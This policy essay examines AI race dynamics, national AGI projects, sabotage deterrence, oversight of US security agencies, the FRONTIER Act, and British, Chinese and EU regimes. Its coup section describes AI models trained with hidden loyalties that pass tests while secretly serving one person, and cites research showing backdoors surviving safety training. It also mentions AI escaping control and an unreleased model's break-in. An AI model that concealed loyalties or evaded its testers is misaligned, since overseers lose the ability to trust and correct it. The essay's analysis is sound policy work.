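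A merger could still help by giving the Americans a bigger lead. In the model, when every team knows where the others stand, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means a 40% chance. A national project that pooled the companies' chips might get such a lead if China did not do the same.

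Because intelligence agencies track rivals' progress, their involvement would also change what the teams know. For two bitter rivals with µ at 2, the danger is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows a competitor is close has more reason to cut corners. At lower enmity, this knowledge can instead reduce the danger, as the first row of the table shows.

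These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for a real AI race. The model also leaves out inspectors, regulators and treaties. It is useful mainly as a check on the intuition that fewer teams must mean less danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes later work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too. If that is right, verifying restraint would do more good than a merger.

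### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024) compares the two arrangements in more detail. The research group calls its analysis a rough note and mainly concludes that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. The group's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good.

Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies have reasons to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

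The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling computing power might speed up American work, and a larger lead would allow the project to slow down later, when the systems became dangerous. But a bigger bureaucracy might waste the advantage, and China might respond by centralising its own AI work or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified its project by the need to beat China would also find it hard to tell voters it was pausing.

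A single project would have fewer security systems to defend against theft and more money to defend them with. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it would employ more people who could betray it than the separate companies do now. Forethought thinks the government could get the same security benefit without a merger by providing or requiring strong security for several companies.

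Forethought opposes centralising mainly because it would give so much power to one organisation close to the president. It also puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, which it admits is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer a single project, if they believed such a project would be more careful.

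### Deterrence by sabotage

A national project might also provoke sabotage by rival states. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any great power would try to stop another from building a superintelligence. They expect a state with sole control of superintelligence to be able to dominate even nuclear-armed rivals, so those rivals would sabotage the project first. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres.

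*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none should think the bid worth making. The paper therefore opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which it argues would give China an obvious reason to attack.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state crosses a usable line when it has a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals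 have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold.

A state must also be able to see that its rival has crossed the line. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better training method, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the usual signs, such as chips and computing power, are an unreliable guide to progress, so a state might attack too early or too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, points out that the scheme works only if outsiders can detect some stage of development in time to stop it. Abecassis fears that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months or years. Neither side has data, because no company has yet fully automated its research.

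Threats to sabotage a rival's project may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state which gives up its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would still have to spend heavily on defending itself, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

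*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to AGI lacks the restraint that retaliation creates between nuclear powers. In its model, a nuclear first strike makes sense only if the prize exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the initial cost. If π is 0.1, D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to exceed 910, so the threat of retaliation makes waiting attractive. In a race to AGI, the paper argues, the loser cannot retaliate against a winner who controls the AI, and both suffer if the winner loses control, so a state gains little safety by holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage does not depend on retaliation because it happens before anyone has won, but this answers the objection only if the sabotage succeeds in time.

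The closest real case is Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a parallel. A computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but the programme continued, and by 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. This fits the view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence would slow AI development but not stop it permanently. Unlike China or the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

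*Against racing to AGI* raises another problem with combining deterrence and better security. If a project became immune to cyberattack, a frightened rival could attack it only with missiles. A government project at SL5 would be very hard to steal from, but its defenses would also block the milder forms of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. In practice, that means leaving some weaknesses that a foreign service can use, which a security agency is unlikely to accept.

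Others at RAND would rather make losing the race less disastrous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also start from resilience, modeled on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In Armstrong's terms, a country that could withstand a rival's superintelligence would have a lower e and less reason to cut corners on safety. Nobody knows whether a country could withstand one, but stronger computer networks would be useful either way.

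### What secrecy would do to outside safety research

Outsiders at Amazon, Britain's AI Security Institute and METR found several of the most important safety problems of 2026. A secret government project could invite outside testers with security clearances, but there would be fewer of them and they could not publish freely. Academics could still study older or openly available models, but these may not have the same faults as the newest ones.

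Nuclear weapons offer some evidence of how safety fares in a secret state programme. In the mid-1970s, engineers at the Sandia laboratory warned that a fire or crash might set off some older American weapons. The Air Force kept one of these weapons, a missile, on its alert bombers until 1990, and removed it only after newspapers and Congress had taken up the danger. Secrecy did not prevent good safety research, since the state's own experts found the fault, but it kept away outsiders who might have forced the Air Force to act sooner.

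Some safety findings should stay secret for a while, such as a working method for removing a model's safeguards. But the White House has gone well beyond that by telling CAISI to stop publishing its findings altogether. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement. This matters for states as much as companies, since China has little reason to believe in precautions it cannot see.

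### Would agencies slow development or hasten it?

So far, American agencies have held back finished models, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but not research. A company can still use a withheld model to help build the next one. The pauses in training in 2026 were OpenAI's and Anthropic's own decisions. The officials now in charge of AI policy have orders to keep the United States ahead, and they would probably run a national project with the same goal.

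The Manhattan Project also casts doubt on the hope that a government with a comfortable lead would slow down. American scientists joined it largely because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The work continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. The war with Japan gave officials another reason to continue, so the case is an imperfect test. But a large project also has staff, budgets and military plans that depend on its success, and these give a government reason to continue even after it learns that its rival is far behind.

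A government could slow AI development without running it. Forethought suggests that developers might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This rule would restrain American companies equally, so none would fall behind the others by being careful. It would not bind China, and the United States would have to decide how much of its lead it was willing to give up. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a joint project between governments, which could in principle include China. Forethought describes the series as unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

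## Who checks the security agencies?

Forethought opposes a single national project mainly because it would give so much power to so few people. A weaker version of that objection applies to what the US government already does. Officials see some new models before the public does and help choose who else gets them early. In June 2026 they took two models off the market by letter. Congress, courts, inspectors general, whistleblowers and reporters can restrain officials who abuse such powers, but only if they find out about the abuse.

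### How a few people could seize power with AI

Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it after losing an election, needs soldiers to obey, officials to process the orders, and engineers to keep the electricity and phones on. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard, and they describe three mechanisms.

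Rulers need the cooperation of people who can refuse orders, and AI could remove that check. Software that obeys whoever heads the organisation could replace the people who fly the drones, run the police databases and draft the orders.

AI could also have hidden loyalties. Someone who controls a model's training could make it behave normally in tests while secretly serving him. If several ministries and armed services then adopted the model, it would be working for him in all of them. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that when they deliberately trained models to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, the behaviour could survive standard safety training. This does not show that anyone has secretly built such loyalties into a model in actual use, but ordinary testing might well miss them.

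The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. A small group with far better AI than anyone else could use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

State involvement would reduce some of these dangers when the plotter is a company executive. Government testers could look for hidden loyalties and would be more likely to know if a developer was keeping a much stronger model to itself. But a president already commands the armed forces and would only need to make them more obedient, whereas an executive would first have to get control of them. Military use of AI therefore makes replacement more dangerous, whoever builds the model. Exclusive access would pass from the company to the state. The June order gives the government up to 30 days alone with a new model, and a merged national project might be ahead of everyone else for years. Hidden loyalties would be harder to install if rival agencies and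 outside auditors could inspect the training, and easier in a secret project with one training team.

The argument assumes AI much more capable than any now in use. No current model can replace an army, and no one could overthrow a government just by having a month of sole access to a model that finds software flaws. A plotter would also have to trust the AI completely, since he would have got rid of the people who could restrain it, and he might end up handing power to it. But officials could commit smaller abuses with the models and powers they have now.

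### One party gets the model first

In an example from the Center for American Progress, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported this happening. But officials would have a respectable reason to include a party, because foreign hackers target parties, as they did the Democrats in 2016.

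With several weeks' head start, the favoured party could find and fix flaws in its own systems while its opponent's remained vulnerable. It could also use the model for ordinary campaign work, such as searching an opponent's record. The developer would have to agree to the choice of partner, which is some protection. But a company that had seen the Commerce Department shut down Claude Fable 5 might be reluctant to oppose the White House.

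The Center for American Progress also imagines a president who blocks one company's model but allows one from a competitor his family has invested in. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from a law and policy institute at New York University, notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Donations do not prove favouritism, but without published criteria, a company whose model was blocked could not tell whether the model had failed a test or the company had donated too little.

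### What the existing checks can reach

Officials now influence access to AI through the unpublished framework, letters to individual companies and the choice of trusted partners. Each check reaches some of these better than others:

| Check | Unpublished framework | Letter to one company | Choice of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Can demand the NSA's part | Mostly a matter for other committees | Can ask the NSA, but no clear duty to volunteer names |
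| Inspectors general | Each can examine its own agency's part | Commerce's can examine it | None covers the White House |
| Courts | Open-records suits, except for classified parts | If the company or a customer sues | If someone left out learns of it |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, through official channels | Yes, though the company already knows | Perhaps the best chance |
| Press | Has already reported parts of it | Easily, if the company talks | Only through leaks |

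**Congress.** The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, so the NSA would find it hard to refuse to show them its classified benchmark. But the Treasury and CISA, which helped write the framework, answer mainly to other committees. On export controls, Commerce answers mainly to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees.

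On 3 August five Democratic senators sent the administration an open letter with nine questions. Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees, led the effort (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Mark Warner, the intelligence committee's vice chair, also signed. The letter asked which standards the government used, so the committee's private briefings had probably not told him. He may also have wanted the answers made public, and officials had only just finished the framework.

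In the letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the senators also asked what legal authority allowed officials to stipulate changes to a developer's model, even informally, while an export penalty was possible, and how officials recorded those changes. This is a good question to ask about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI changed the model during its talks with the government and did not say how. Without a written record, an inspector or judge would have little to examine later.

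The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, but as members of the minority they could not compel one. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas. A president can fight a subpoena in court for years, so withholding money may work better. Congress could refuse to pay for the NSA's part in the framework until members have read the framework, provided it can get that condition into a bill the president will sign. In June the Brennan Center described Congress as "missing in action" because it had neither created an independent testing body nor set binding security standards.

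**Inspectors general** are watchdogs inside departments and agencies who can read classified files. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether Howard Lutnick followed the 2018 export law when he wrote to Anthropic, and the NSA's could check whether the Director applied the same threshold to every model. They can recommend changes but not reverse a decision. The defense secretary may stop his department's inspector general from pursuing certain intelligence matters, as long as he tells Congress. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, but the White House has no inspector general.

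President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them. Their successors may hesitate to investigate a policy he cares about. Agency staff who might object to an improper order have also been under pressure. The Brennan Center describes a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 and says CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

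**Courts.** Export law limits how a company can challenge a letter, and judges tend to defer on secret matters. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia while civilian engineers were testing secret equipment on board. Three widows sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over the accident report. The Supreme Court accepted this refusal in 1953, although no judge had read the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it contained little about the equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance. The government still uses the resulting state secrets privilege to withhold evidence.

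Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon had opposite results, which shows that courts vary in how much they defer. The company won in California partly because an official had put his complaints about it in a memo, and officials who write less down will be harder to catch. In the party example, the Democrats would have a strong First Amendment claim, because the government may not hand out benefits according to political loyalty. But they would first have to find out that officials had left them out, and then prove why.

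**Whistleblowers.** An NSA employee who saw this happen could complain to an inspector general and, through that office, to the intelligence committees. The law forbids retaliation, but intelligence staff who face it have to rely mainly on reviews inside the executive branch. Most other federal workers can eventually take a retaliation case to court.

The executive branch can also delay complaints meant for Congress. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress for weeks because Justice Department lawyers had concluded it did not concern an intelligence activity. The committees received it after the dispute became public. Lawyers could raise the same objection to an official's complaint that the government had favoured one party's access to a chatbot.

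The developer's staff would know who the partners were, but they have less protection under federal law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included whistleblower protections in a draft AI bill, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal*. In July they introduced one part of that draft as the Frontier Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the act from Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protections.

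**The press.** Reporters have been the most effective check on the framework so far, because they uncovered most of what the public knows about it. Semafor found that officials told companies they would not publish the framework and, on the same day, said they were planning a public event to promote it. But reporters cannot demand documents, and their sources take a risk. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a rule that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak investigations.

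### What the Frontier Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also sets a procedure for using this power. It defines such a risk as a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a weapon that is not publicly available.

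The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect at once. He would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and he would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing he would have to show the company everything he had relied on and prove that the evidence supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, or about 37 if the company asked for a hearing on the first day. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days. He could renew it any number of times, but only with new findings each time.

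Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. But the copies would go to the commerce and judiciary committees rather than the intelligence committees, which have more practice with classified evidence. The public would see final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with sensitive passages removed and the removals explained. A provisional order that simply expired would never have to become public.

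Under these rules, Anthropic would have seen the evidence against Fable 5 and could have contested it. But the bill would have kept the company out of court, because the ban lasted 18 days and judges could review a provisional order only after a final one. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but a company that thought officials were punishing it for its opinions would apparently have to wait for a final order, and if none came, no court would hear the complaint. Judges should be able to hear such claims from the first day.

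The most useful clause makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to bypass it. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, which might even include a polite request like the one to OpenAI. But it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and a future Secretary could do the same.

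The bill would do little to address the coup argument. It would make the largest developers hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to examine their safety practices at least every six months. These organisations would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But they would monitor the companies rather than the security agencies, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The Secretary would appoint the new official in charge of licensing them, without needing Senate approval. The bill also would not make the choice of trusted partners visible, because giving one party early access does not count as restricting a model on safety grounds.

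The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill because it does not fix technical standards in law and lets the Commerce Department intervene only when danger is imminent. That restraint is sensible because the department could shut down a company's main product. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. It does not seem to have moved by early December, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

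Proposals other than the AI Kill Switch Act are less developed. A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST within 90 days of becoming law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on a model. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can do that only by passing a measure that the president may veto, so an override would usually need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

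### Publishing the rules without helping adversaries

In September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation led the group. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also pointed out that Congress would struggle to write a law on the subject without seeing the administration's version.

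Forlini found that officials have not clearly explained why they kept the framework secret. The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure would help adversaries. This is true of the NSA's tests and even more of a list of trusted partners. Thieves could use the list to learn which organisations had a powerful unreleased model and target the weakest, which might be a small hospital.

But the argument for secrecy does not apply to the rules for choosing partners, and the partners' names are much less useful to thieves once the model is on general sale. The government could give the full list of partners to the intelligence committees and an inspector general immediately, and publish it 30 days after release. It could also bar political parties from early access, or offer it to all the main parties on the same terms. Publishing the list would expose an unfair choice, but perhaps only after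 the election, so the inspector general would need to see the list before partners received the model.

Secrecy can help adversaries too. The five senators argued that foreign customers who cannot predict when Washington will cut off an American model will buy Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese developer roughly doubled after the ban on Fable 5. The rise may have had other causes, and nobody has shown that customers switched in large numbers. But a hospital in Denmark that lost Fable overnight would reasonably want to know what might lead to another cutoff.

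### Rules inside the models

Disclosure does not help much against a leader who no longer cares what the public knows. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also want rules built into the models that governments use. A military model would refuse to help with a coup, whoever gave the order, much as soldiers must refuse a plainly unlawful command. Developers and governments would publish these rules, and outside testers would check the models for hidden loyalties. Governments would also avoid depending on a single model, so that one corrupted system could not disable every safeguard.

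Anthropic already instructs Claude, in a published constitution, to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the company says the document covers its general models and does not fully fit some specialised ones. The models that armed forces use are the most relevant to a coup, and outsiders know the least about how developers train them.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling could let the Pentagon shut out a supplier for building in this safeguard, if training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it. A supplier might still be allowed to train a model to refuse only unlawful orders, because the Pentagon demands only "any lawful use". But a president attempting a coup would have lawyers to call his orders lawful, and the model would have to decide whether the orders were constitutional, perhaps within seconds and with false information. A model that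 refused too readily could also fail a missile crew in a real attack.

A workable rule would probably cover only a few clear cases, such as using force to stop an election or to arrest members of Congress for their votes. Congress would have to write it into procurement law, so that a supplier who followed it could not be labelled a supply chain risk. The NSA or another agency with access to the weights could still try to train the model to stop refusing. Someone outside that agency would need to test the copy in use, and test it again after every update.

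## How do Britain, China and the European Union handle the same problem?

In the United States, an intelligence agency decides which models count as dangerous, and developers hand them over voluntarily. Officials who wanted to withdraw a model in June 2026 had to stretch export law to do it. Other governments have made different arrangements:

| | Britain | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
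| Who tests models | The AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office | The developer, then the internet regulator | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses |
| Does an intelligence service take part? | It advises and shares research | Not publicly known, though it can demand help | The EU has no spy agency of its own |
| Is testing compulsory? | No | Yes, for services offered to the Chinese public | Yes, for the largest models sold in the EU |
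| Who can stop a release? | Nobody has a specific power | The regulator, by refusing registration | The Commission, once a model is on sale |

### Britain's civilian testers

The AI Security Institute employs researchers and civil servants. It belonged to the science department until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a warning from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

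GCHQ is the British counterpart of the NSA, and its National Cyber Security Centre helps the public and businesses defend themselves against cyberattacks. Both have had links with the AI Security Institute from the start. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. When ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, they promised closer work with the national security community, including the centre. In September 2026 the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

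GCHQ can therefore advise the institute and probably sees many of its results. But no public document lets GCHQ designate a model as dangerous or choose who gets it early. It is less clear what happens to software flaws that a model finds during a British test. GCHQ runs Britain's procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, so it has the same conflict of interest as the NSA.

No law requires developers to give the institute anything. If its testers found a model dangerous, ministers could ask the company to hold it back. Ministers can block a foreign takeover of a British AI company on security grounds, but they can't use that power against a chatbot sold from California. On 30 November, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the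 G20 group of large economies to agree in November 2027 to a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would include checks by independent experts.

### How Washington interrupted British access

The June export letter barred every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exception for allied governments. Downing Street lobbied for an exception, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). The first relaxation of the ban helped only American organisations and their staff, so the British testers presumably had to wait until the Commerce Department withdrew the ban on 30 June.

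On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so there was no general ban at that point. According to a Financial Times story retold in Russian in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, some British officials suspected that the White House had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, but nobody has confirmed this.

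Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since dropped the request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

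The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. When Bloomberg asked how long the access would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

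A gap of a few weeks matters because defenders have little time to prepare. The AI Security Institute estimates that recent open-weight models match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The United States also loses out when it excludes the British, because the institute has far more money than its American counterpart and still publishes its findings.

### Registration and censorship in China

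Since August 2023, China has required any company offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and register the chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator, which also runs internet censorship, had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

In China, the company first tests its own model, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions required by a 2024 technical standard. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that the standard treats as forbidden, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Officials then question the model themselves, the Financial Times reported in 2024. The company cannot lawfully launch the model if they refuse registration, and no American agency has such a clear power over releases.

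But these tests mostly cover what a chatbot says. The standard's list of risks begins with content that threatens state power or socialist values, so a model that could break into a power grid might pass if it gave politically acceptable answers about Taiwan. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would have been little help in a case like OpenAI's July break-in, which happened during internal testing.

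The Chinese government is talking more about these dangers. In the summer President Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities, and Fangcun AI, a Chinese start-up, evaluates models for safety. In October outside researchers reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

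### What Chinese security services can demand

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Anyone who obstructs intelligence officers risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Officers must respect people's rights under the law, but companies have no clear way to contest a request in court. American agencies can also secretly compel companies to hand over data, but Yahoo was able to challenge such an order before judges in 2007, although it lost.

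The state can also influence companies through shareholdings and reporting rules. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got one of its three board seats. Since September of that year, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. If a developer used AI to find hundreds of flaws in its own software, the intelligence service might therefore learn of them before customers could install the fixes.

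Chinese officials reportedly restrict researchers' travel too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had been required to hand in their passports. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is not known how many people are affected. They suggest that Beijing treats its AI researchers as the United States treats people with access to nuclear secrets, although the researchers work for private companies.

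None of this shows that intelligence officers work inside Chinese laboratories. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence operations, but the US government published no proof. Public sources do not show whether the Ministry of State Security tests models before release or receives copies of unreleased weights. DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors publish the weights of their best-known models, so the ministry can download those without asking the companies.

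### Europe's powers and their limits

Of the governments compared here, the EU has the strongest published powers over developers, but they apply late. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

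Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, whereas Anthropic could not easily challenge the June letter in court.

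The EU's AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The European Commission has no clear right to test a model in the weeks before its launch, when the NSA and the British institute do much of their work. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code under which they send the Commission a safety report by the time of release. The code also gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about its agents, though a company might argue that the act does not cover a break-in by an unreleased model.

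The other large gap is national security, which the EU's founding treaties leave to the member states. The act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. It still covers a commercial chatbot that a defence ministry also buys, but it would not cover a version built only for intelligence agencies, like Anthropic's Claude Gov. The Commission therefore could not settle a European dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and each government would have to deal with its own supplier.

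EU member states can involve their security officials. In 2025, France set up an AI evaluation institute directed jointly by its economy ministry and the office that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. The institute, like its British counterpart, cannot compel developers to cooperate.

European access also depends on Washington. After the June ban, the Commission called security a "shared concern" and warned against discriminating against partners, Minval Politika reported. If the Commission demanded access to a model that an American export order barred foreigners from seeing, the developer could obey both only by leaving the European market. The Commission does not seem to have ordered the withdrawal of any model by early December.

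### The American and Chinese channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its official word for AI, and claimed that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

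The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents strayed into a Chinese power network, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not an attack. The investor Stephen Wu asked what counts as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel.

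A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Neither government can warn the other about an incident that its own companies have not reported. American developers took weeks or months to disclose their incidents, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

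Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the two countries' 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which reported his remarks, quoted the Chinese news agency Xinhua only on Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control.

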